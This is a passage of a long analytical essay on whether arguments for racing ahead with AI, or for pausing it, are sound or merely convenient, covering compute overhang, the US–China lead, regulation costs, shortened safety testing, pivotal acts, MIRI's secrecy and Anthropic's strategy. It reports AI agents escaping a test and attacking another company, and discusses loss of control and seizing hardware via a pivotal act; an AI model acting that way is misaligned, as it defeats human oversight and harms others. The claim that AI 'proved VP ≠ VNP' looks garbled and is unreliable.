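A reader of their essay suggested rough figures for the trade. Suppose half of AI progress comes from better and more plentiful chips and half from better methods, and developers stop work for a year while the chips keep improving. When they resume, they can use a year of hardware improvements at once, so they make six months of progress almost immediately. The world gets twelve extra months at the current level of AI but loses six months at the levels just above it. The pause is a bad trade only if a month at those levels is worth more than two months at the current one.

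It might be, if those levels are the dangerous ones. But in this model the jump comes right after the pause, so a pause several years before AGI would not shorten the final approach to it. The model is a reason not to pause just before AGI, or to limit chips as well as training during such a pause, but it is a much weaker reason to hurry years in advance.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. They point out that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might still be clever enough to design much more efficient successors, thousands of which could then run on the same machines. There is plenty of room for improvement, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much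 as a large light bulb. If training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, there will also be an overhang as soon as training ends, however early that is. And nobody yet knows how to build an AI that reliably cares about what its designers want, and building one sooner does not solve that problem.

Their point about training is the hardest for Altman to answer, because it means that hurrying does not remove the overhang. He could still argue that hurrying makes the overhang smaller.

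### OpenAI's search for chips

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, doubted that Altman would raise anything like that sum, but calculated that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would mean a larger overhang, which Altman had called dangerous a year earlier. In 2025 OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion.

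Lovely called this a contradiction and asked Altman to explain if he had changed his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that the overhang had been an "excuse", that Altman's rush to build computing hardware showed it was hollow, and that AI executives will use whatever argument they think might work.

The best defense of OpenAI is that an overhang consists of *unused* computing power. Customers and researchers were waiting for chips in 2024, so they would have used each new one immediately. Developers would have learned what slightly larger models could do before they had the hardware for much larger ones. Someone who works on AI chips added, in a discussion of Lovely's article, that such chips suit particular kinds of model, so a very different and more dangerous kind might not run well on them. OpenAI could also say that if it did not pay for the chips, somebody else would.

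This reply makes Altman's position more consistent, but it gives up much of the original argument. He had expected a slow takeoff because chips would be scarce, yet he was trying to make them plentiful. Chips used to serve customers one day can run something else the next. If each copy of the first AGI needs 100 chips, a world with a million suitable chips could run 10,000 copies, and a world with ten million could run 100,000.

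The chip plans are therefore some evidence that the overhang was not Altman's main reason for hurrying, though he may have changed his mind or had other things to weigh as chief executive. They are not evidence that overhangs are harmless. Lovely's criticism depends on Altman having been right about the danger, because if he was wrong, there would be no reason to object to making more chips on that ground.

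The other half of Altman's plan was to slow down later. OpenAI wrote that coordination to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important, and that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the essay to a statement from ExxonMobil that promised to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. Such promises are easy for a company to make, and no one can judge them until the time comes.

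By September 2026 that time had arguably come. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just begun to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. The company had also paused some training after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted safety rules to be mandatory. This is some evidence that the company was sincere, although it was still training and releasing new models.

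Pachocki gave a different reason from Altman's for training much smarter models quickly. The strongest argument he could see was the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular if other people will build dangerous systems anyway, because defenders would then need something at least as good. But the argument depends heavily on that assumption. It is also a stronger argument for giving new models to defenders first than for selling them to everybody.

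As for coordination, the handful of like-minded Western companies that Hadshar and Lintz described now have Chinese competitors a few months behind them. If agreement would have been easy for a time in 2023, developers spent most of that time competing. A commenter on Altman's essay had already warned that short timelines might help with coordination only if companies really tried to coordinate, and that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shortened timelines while making coordination harder.

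### The race with China

The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The director in the invented example made much the same claim about releasing first.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect other examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vice President J. D. Vance worried that an American pause could leave people "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson take "alignment" here to mean whether AI does what people intend. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state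 AI laws also invoked the race. One lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

These speakers all describe the same race but draw very different conclusions from it. Vance argued against a pause, Hegseth against delay in the armed forces, and the lobbyist against almost every kind of state law. A pause might end America's lead, but a law about chatbots in schools might not affect it, so evidence of a race does not support all three arguments equally.

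### Does a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when somebody reached the Moon, but a country ahead in AI this year has to stay ahead next year too. Being first with an ordinary technology seldom brings lasting power. Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries. Today every developed country has it.

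They also argue that knowledge about AI leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. It kept the method secret, but competitors now knew that such a model was possible, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

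Some technological leads do last for decades. Only a few companies or countries have been able to build stealth aircraft or the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that these technologies depend on factories, huge investments and skills that people can learn only on the job, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers and employees who change jobs. AI chips are more like stealth aircraft in this respect, so America's lead in chips is likely to outlast its lead in models. Arbel and Tokson think policy should concentrate on chips, data centres and electricity.

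AI that improves itself is the most serious counter-example. Suppose two countries are six months apart and their AI doubles in ability every year. The leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement shortened the doubling time to a month, the same six months would make it 64 times as capable. The follower would still be only six months behind, but the leader might be able to do something in that time that the follower could never undo.

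Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would go this way. Returns usually diminish, and AI would still need chips and electricity, which China can supply quickly. (In 2024 China added generating capacity equal to about a third of the American grid's, which is a lot, but they exaggerate when they write that it added more than the entire grid has.) They also note that a country could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering or crippling its competitor, or by threatening to. They say anyone who wants that should argue for it openly instead of talking about winning a race.

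Since they wrote in May 2026, new evidence has made self-improvement harder to dismiss. In August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person, according to figures in Kahn's article. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took an agent between four and eight hours. So AI seems to help researchers greatly but still to need them. A government that expects AI to do research without people soon has a much better reason to care about six months than one that thinks of AI as another kind of electricity.

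### How long is the lead in late 2026?

Western experts generally estimate that the best American models are about six months ahead of the best Chinese ones, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, New York Times, September 2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that since January the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months behind on average. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

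Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models were four to six months behind on the public sets and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can prepare a model, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen, so the private tests are likely to be the better guide. The gap may also be wider in the skills that matter most to armies and spies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

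In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. The US could still be six months ahead, because two models that both score close to full marks will differ little in score, however long the weaker one took to get there. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, which benefits from looking strong, as Khrushchev did during the missile gap. A small reported gap is also useful to American companies that dislike regulation.

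The gap could grow again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. But in September, an expert quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) had called the gap "narrow and fragile".

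All these figures compare released models, and the gap between the most advanced models inside the laboratories may be larger or smaller. Four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate of America's lead. That is a real lead, but a year's pause by America alone could easily erase it.

### What would safety rules cost?

A six-month lead rules out regulation only if regulation would use up much of that lead. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimates the cost of the main safety bills then being debated in California, New York and Congress. The bills would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits that run such tests spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander allows $25 million for a company. Training GPT-6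 would probably cost at least $25 billion, a thousand times as much. People who had worked at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the true cost of complying to perhaps 1% of the cost of training. He allows another 1% for stricter rules later.

He thinks America has ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years. If rules make training 2% more expensive, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Assuming every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, this shortens the lead by three to six days. American and Chinese models are closer together than he supposed, which makes the reduction even smaller, because ten times the computing power must then be worth less time.

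Selling advanced chips to China would shrink the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites an estimate that it could reduce America's tenfold advantage to about twofold, which by the same conversion would be a loss of 8 to 17 months. Yet some people who oppose safety rules because of China supported selling it chips, including David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. They said China would otherwise learn to make its own. That could be right, but someone who holds this view cannot consistently treat a few days' delay from safety rules as a national emergency.

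In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts many of these points but not the 1–2% figure. He thinks rules do the most harm by slowing down everything else a company does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he thinks the department holds the business back by much more than that. He also thinks rules tend to accumulate and may put off talented young engineers. He adds that Alexander relies on the claim that China doesn't really believe in superintelligence, which "feels quite convenient", since the head of DeepSeek says he does.

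Krishnan gives no total, but one can work out how large the effect would have to be. An extra cost sets a company back once, whereas friction sets it back a little every month. If Chinese developers kept up their present speed and would otherwise match the Americans, a six-month lead would last as follows:

| Slowdown of American developers | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 2% | 25 years |
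| 10% | 5 years |
| 25% | 2 years |
| 50% | 1 year |

Arbel and Tokson believe that Chinese companies depend on copying American ones. If so, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer. Even a 10% slowdown looks tolerable unless the decisive moment is several years away and the race is still close when it comes. A 50% slowdown would be harder to tolerate. The laboratory employees' estimate is more direct evidence than a comparison with Facebook, but they were guessing at the effects of laws that nobody had yet applied, and Alexander wanted the answer to be low.

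The effect of regulation on America's AI lead depends more on the kind of rules than on their number. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* notes that America could require companies to report accidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without slowing AI progress at home. Strict limits on large training runs would slow it. Limits on publishing research or sharing model weights would slow foreign developers more than American ones. Alexander adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead, for example by making companies disclose how they protect their weights from theft. Krishnan replies that companies already guard weights worth billions, and that theft does not seem to drive Chinese progress.

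A compulsory review before release falls in between. A four-month review would use up much of a six-month lead if all work stopped, but a company can train its next model while reviewers examine the last one. The review would delay its sales by four months but its research by much less.

### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

Competition can also weaken voluntary safety checks. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models for dangerous abilities from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3. The newspaper, which spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, attributed the change to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

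OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can make a test faster without making it worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People searching slowly may find something that the designers of an automated test didn't think to look for. OpenAI could have supported its answer by running the short tests on an older model and showing that they caught what the long ones had found.

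Days after the report, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce any such change. Setting these conditions in advance is better than improvising under pressure, but the company would still decide whether they were met, and it has an interest in the outcome.

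### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

Some advocates of racing expect artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, to give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that this is true and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that if both assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous.

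If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded, or to steal the results. China would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. But if China did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. And if China thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

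America might also lose control of the AI it built. A system that could defeat the world's armies would be disastrous if it escaped control. Only very rapid progress could give America such an advantage before rivals caught up, and AI is hardest to control when progress is rapid. Even if a superintelligence stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over Congress and the courts as over China, which would threaten the democracy that racing ahead is supposed to protect.

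Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if the other raced. Their illustrative payoffs, where higher is better, are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 10 each | America 0, China 2 |
| **America races** | America 2, China 0 | 1 each |

With these numbers, America should hold back if it thinks China is more than 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect. But this result depends on treating an open race as nearly as bad as being left behind. If being left behind were worth −20 instead of 0, America would need to be about 72% confident. And if winning alone were worth more than 10, each side would race whatever the other did.

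Readers of the paper also objected that a government might hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, and that AI may improve smoothly from useful products to superintelligence, with no obvious point at which an inspector could say that a banned project had begun. The second objection seems the most serious, because Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, and rely on superintelligence projects being easy to distinguish. Another reader argued that America and China are already racing under other names without having gone to war. That weakens the prediction of an attack, though perhaps neither country yet looks close enough to winning to provoke one.

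Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the argument does not apply to people who merely want America to keep a general lead in technology. It works best against people who describe superintelligence as a decisive weapon when they ask for money and as an ordinary product when they are asked about the risks.

A shorter version, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), proposes that the two countries begin with talks between officials and technical experts. The pace of AI was a prominent topic before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, but Volz and Metz reported that few people expected a serious agreement.

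### The fear of slowing down alone

Without an agreement, a government can reasonably fear slowing down alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America does not build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which America considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

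That example compares building now with never building, but most safety proposals fall in between. Suppose three more months of testing would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 7%, but would give China some chance of building the AI first. The delay is worthwhile if that chance is below about 3%. A government with a lead of six months or more, and no sign of a sudden Chinese advance, could believe the chance is that low for a three-month delay, but could hardly believe it for a year-long pause.

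## Are the safety movement's urgent arguments sound or convenient?

People who fear advanced AI also argue that time to act is running out, and some of the steps they have proposed are more drastic than skipping a review. They usually stand to gain less money than an AI company, but they have reputations, donors and long-held opinions to protect.

### Pivotal acts

The most drastic proposal is the pivotal act, in which one group uses safe AGI to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, writes that he had heard the case for this from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom turned out not to be joking. He sets it out in three steps:

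1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for example with drones that carry small electromagnetic charges.

Critch accepts the first two steps but denies that the third follows. He argues that a company close to AGI will already have built other things that influential outsiders did not believe were possible, and can show those things to them. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the company need not do everything itself at the last minute. Critch wants humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, but he thinks AGI developers are the wrong people to plan it.

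He also argues that merely having such a plan harms a company. It would have to hire people who were willing to attack other people's property, and they would distrust outsiders and eventually one another. Competitors who heard about the plan would be frightened into hurrying. Once the team had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the chief executive would have to worry about employees turning the AGI on the company to serve their own idea of the greater good. No company had tested these predictions. Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to want a pivotal act.

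One reader replied that the argument contains no fallacy, because its supporters expect governments and the United Nations to do nothing, and "humanity should do X" is not a plan if humanity won't do it. This premise fills most of the gap, but it makes the case depend on a forecast about politics, where AI researchers have no special expertise. Another reader suspected that some founders of the field distrusted regulation because they were libertarians, in which case the forecast was convenient for them.

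The second step is also open to doubt. Another reader asked why a safe AGI could not protect people by improving their defences or deterring attacks, without destroying anyone's hardware, but conceded that reckless projects might overtake a cautious one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of pivotal acts. In a passage Critch quotes, he argues that any AI powerful enough to prevent other AGIs cannot be safe merely by being weak. His example of a sufficient act was burning all GPUs, the chips that run most AI. Critch's alternative was an "AI immune system", a network that would detect rogue AI and shut down its hardware, with different countries and companies each building a part. Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are,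 and that a vague plan only sounds gentler.

This is a fair criticism of the immune system, but a company acting alone would face the same questions and have less authority to answer them. It would also struggle to obey the rule Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 against seizing power for the good of the group.

A more general objection is that the safety of complicated systems seldom comes from heroic acts. Engineers protect a nuclear power station with many overlapping precautions, and a critic of pivotal acts expected most AI safety to come about similarly. A defender replied that this rule of thumb cannot show whether AGI is an exception, and that people who rely on the rule too heavily will die if AGI is one.

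The fact that a heroic act is sometimes the best choice in an emergency gives no reason to think that AGI is such a case. If it is the best choice in one emergency out of fifty, then to conclude that it is probably best in a particular emergency, a person needs evidence that is about fifty times more likely to appear in those rare cases than in the others. A frightening story about reckless rivals is much weaker evidence than that, because people can tell one in most emergencies. Defenders of pivotal acts pointed out that delaying AGI for a few years helps only if somebody has a plan for using those years, and that people who proposed delays often had none.

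The pessimism about governments has not held up very well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had shared it, but MIRI (2024) reported that the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. The release of ChatGPT had helped, much as Critch thought a surprising demonstration would. MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than anything else it knew of.

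### Secret research at MIRI

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. Soares (2018) gave the reasons in *2018 Update*, beginning with "we're in a hurry". Soares argued that researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas or defend their intuitions to a wide audience, and that few outsiders had found those ideas useful anyway.

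The other main reason was that MIRI's discoveries might be dangerous. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would make an AI's goals easier to understand and control, but what it found might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of the kind of discovery that would be safe to publish, because it keeps track of the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers any faster. Probability theory, however, was central to the invention of modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own discoveries would resemble. Researchers who worried about this avoided promising ideas, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings.

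Hurry is a stronger reason if AGI is near, while the danger is a stronger reason if AGI is far off, because other developers then have time to turn MIRI's ideas into more powerful AI. Soares recognised this, and wrote that he would not be comfortable with a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

Secrecy therefore looked best whether AGI was near or far, which could mean that it was a robust policy or that MIRI already wanted it. It was somewhat convenient, since Soares disliked trying to publish academic papers and thought no AI journal or conference suited MIRI's kind of result. But he also listed substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism, and would help other researchers less. Secrecy, unlike publication, could at least be reversed later.

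Outsiders could check very little of MIRI's work. MIRI still published some research but warned that it was not representative. A reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors accepted that secrecy might be necessary, but noted that MIRI would be just as silent if it had discovered nothing, or if its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets. A reader replied that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was public. But someone else recalled that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had made a substantial donation because it liked one of MIRI's published papers.

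Donors now had to rely mainly on what MIRI wrote about itself, and they continued to give. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and expected spending of slightly over $7.4 million. The update also said that the secret project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI gave up on the project partly because progress was too slow for the deadline it expected. Most of its other research remained private by default, and in January 2023 an outsider's *Has private AGI research made independent safety research* still described the policy as in force.

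Ambitious research often fails, so this outcome does not show that secrecy was a mistake. MIRI deserves credit for announcing a failure that outsiders could not have discovered. But if outsiders had seen the work, they might have been able to tell Soares whether the ideas were dangerous and which of his three explanations was right, perhaps sooner.

When MIRI's secrecy policy began, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the policy was useful because the field would learn what such secrecy does. The field learned less than he hoped, since the secrecy also hid most of the evidence. Jessica Taylor's 2019 complaint about timelines that rest on secret reasons does not apply here, because MIRI was hiding technical ideas and said openly that its staff disagreed about timelines.

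### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use that time to develop shared safety rules with outside experts. It called for governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Gary Marcus, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

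The letter did give reasons for acting soon. It said that AI was beginning to compete with people at general tasks and that the laboratories were racing. OpenAI had also written that independent review before training might be important "at some point", and the letter replied, "That point is now."

The letter made a better case for the problem's importance than for a particular deadline. It called for a six-month pause without estimating how long the safety rules would take to write, or explaining why danger would begin just above GPT-4 and not two models later. GPT-4 was the most powerful model anyone had released, and six months was short enough that a company might conceivably agree.

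A weakly supported deadline matters less here than in the director's case, because the signatories wanted to add a safety check rather than skip one, and laboratories can end a pause whenever they like. By the rough figures for the compute overhang, a six-month pause would have led to a jump of about three months' progress, probably long before AGI. The demand for a government moratorium was more drastic, because legislators would have had to impose it with little debate.

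Many signatories already favoured a pause. The Future of Life Institute had warned about AI for years, and Russell had published a book in 2019 about the danger of losing control of AI. They would probably have welcomed a pause at any time, so their support is weak evidence that March 2023 was the right moment. Most of the academics who signed had no large models to stop training. Musk had just incorporated his own AI company, xAI, and a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have helped it catch up.

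Bengio's signature on the letter is more informative. He had spent his career developing deep learning and had once thought AGI was far away, but changed his mind after seeing ChatGPT. Few people at the leading laboratories signed, but they had the most to lose, so one would expect this whether the letter was right or wrong.

Yudkowsky refrained from signing the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and MIRI made an international halt its main aim. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organization had lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time and gained some hope that governments would agree to stop.

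The argument for a long halt does not depend on AGI being months away. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. They wanted a long halt because they expected alignment to take even longer, so the length of the halt at least followed from their view of the problem. The argument also needs separate evidence that governments could enforce such a halt and that it would be worth giving up the benefits of advanced AI for so long.

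The laboratories did not agree to a pause. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and for about a year no rival released a model clearly better than GPT-4. A six-month pause might therefore have stopped very little. But the signatories' broader concern was that developers should agree on safety rules before building much more powerful models. That concern looks more reasonable in retrospect, since OpenAI's chief scientist was asking for shared limits in 2026.

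### Anthropic's case for building frontier AI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They argue that someone will build powerful AI whether or not they do, and that it is safer for people who worry about its dangers to be among the leaders. A company at the frontier can study the most advanced models and influence both its competitors and the government. The director gives the board a similar argument.

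Even if other companies would build advanced AI anyway, a new competitor may affect how soon and how carefully they do it. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. A new, careful company with a one-in-four chance of leading would reduce the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition made everyone hurry, and this added three percentage points, the risk would be 20.5%, and it would have been better not to start the company. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

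The argument is very convenient for Anthropic, whose founders concluded that the best thing for safety was work that they were good at and that could make them rich. There is also some evidence that they believed it. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back partly to avoid starting a race. In early 2026 it refused to let the American military use its AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. According to Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract with weaker protections. Anthropic was willing to lose business, but a competitor took its place, so being at the frontier gave it less influence than the argument suggests.

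Anthropic also seems to find some arguments from urgency more persuasive than others. In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, wrote in *Import AI 405* that he was reluctant to back policies that would make sense only if powerful AI arrived soon. He thought it would probably arrive before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, and might arrive by late 2026 or 2027. But he had mostly advocated measures that would be useful whenever it came, such as independent testing organisations, better economic data, more electricity, and stronger security at AI companies.

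He thought these would almost certainly be insufficient if AI came very soon. He was nervous about going further, because extreme security would make work at the laboratories miserable, and compulsory testing before release would slow development and could cause a political backlash. He also worried that dramatic warnings about misuse might inspire people to attempt it, and that if nothing happened, policymakers would ignore the next warning.

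A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found it ridiculous that Clark's company worried about testing slowing progress when it also spoke of competition with China and a real chance of human extinction. Another reader replied that, in context, Clark seemed to be arguing for taking the costly measures *more* seriously. The essay supports that reply, since Clark writes that the cheap measures are not enough and that companies like his must help find an answer.

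The criticism still has some merit. Anthropic made a costly bet by building frontier AI without waiting to be sure, and it justifies that bet partly by what others will soon do. It also has more reason than most to want compulsory testing, which would apply to the less careful rivals whose existence is its reason for competing.

The chance of regretting a policy is also not enough reason to reject it. Suppose compulsory testing would do 10 units of good if powerful AI came soon, and 2 units of harm if it did not. Testing would then be worthwhile if the chance of powerful AI coming soon were more than one in six. Clark thought it likely to arrive by January 2029, so to oppose testing he would have to believe that the harm was much larger, or the benefit much smaller, than in this example. He might believe that, since a badly designed law is hard to repeal. Anthropic later supported some binding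 rules, including a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies.

Anthropic has become less willing to stop development unilaterally. It once promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards for them, but in February 2026 it replaced that promise with a weaker one. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. When OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that autumn, Anthropic objected to basing them on pretraining loss, and it continued to release more powerful models.

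Kaplan may be right that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone. But Anthropic first used its rivals' progress as a reason to join the race, and then as a reason not to leave it. If that reasoning has no limit, it would justify keeping up with competitors however dangerous the technology became. A careful company at the frontier is useful only if it acts differently from its rivals, and a promise to stop was one of the easier differences for outsiders to check. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's safety claims, METR agreed that the risk from the company's models was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to the company's precautions.

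### Did the warnings make AI more dangerous?

Marcus accuses people who warn of imminent AGI of undermining their own effort to slow AI down. By saying that AI was about to change the world, he argues, they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He adds that they drew attention away from existing problems such as cybercrime and misinformation, and that people may not listen when AGI really does arrive. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks these campaigners expected politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments and failed to imagine what someone like Hegseth would do.

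Marcus is not hostile to AI safety. He signed the pause letter and thinks even ten or twenty years would be a short time to prepare. But he argues that the warnings were exaggerated and had bad effects.

Events have weakened Marcus's and Mock's objections. In mid-2025 Marcus thought it absurd to expect AI to overcome its problems with reasoning and planning within two or three years, and saw no evidence that it could compete with human scientists. By November 2026 AI had proved that VP ≠ VNP. Mock claimed that the campaigners' predictions were almost all wrong, but AI agents have since escaped from a test and attacked another company.

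The second claim does not depend on the first, because an accurate warning can also start a race. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt described a real possibility, and it helped start the project that built the atomic bomb. Some direct evidence suggests that this happened with AI. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had a motive to tease a critic, but he was in a good position to know.

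It is much harder to show that the warnings explain Hegseth's behaviour. Marcus himself says only "perhaps". Generals and investors had plenty of other reasons to want AI by 2026, including the companies' advertising and their own experience with the products. The warnings probably mattered most in the early years, when few people took AGI seriously and a handful of wealthy converts could start a laboratory.

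### What the advocates gave up

Some people have given up jobs or risked money to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create deep learning, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. He was 75 and could afford to retire, so he gave up less than a younger colleague would have. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

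MIRI has changed its mind against its own interests more than once. Its founders started it in 2000 to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation was working on making AI safe. Twenty years later it put politics ahead of research, its speciality. One person at MIRI publicly disagreed, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best.

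A sceptic could answer that each new strategy gave MIRI a reason to keep operating and its donors a reason to fund it. But if MIRI had only wanted to survive, promoting the research its staff already knew how to do would have been easier than admitting that this research would probably come too late.

Sacrifices like these are good evidence that people are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. The sacrifices still make a warning somewhat more credible, because fewer people would give up so much for a warning they had only weak reasons to believe. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his shares is therefore better evidence of danger than a warning from someone whose salary depends on donors' fears. But it is little help in deciding whether a pause should last six months, or whether anybody should burn the world's GPUs.

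## Which questions help to tell a sound claim from a convenient one?

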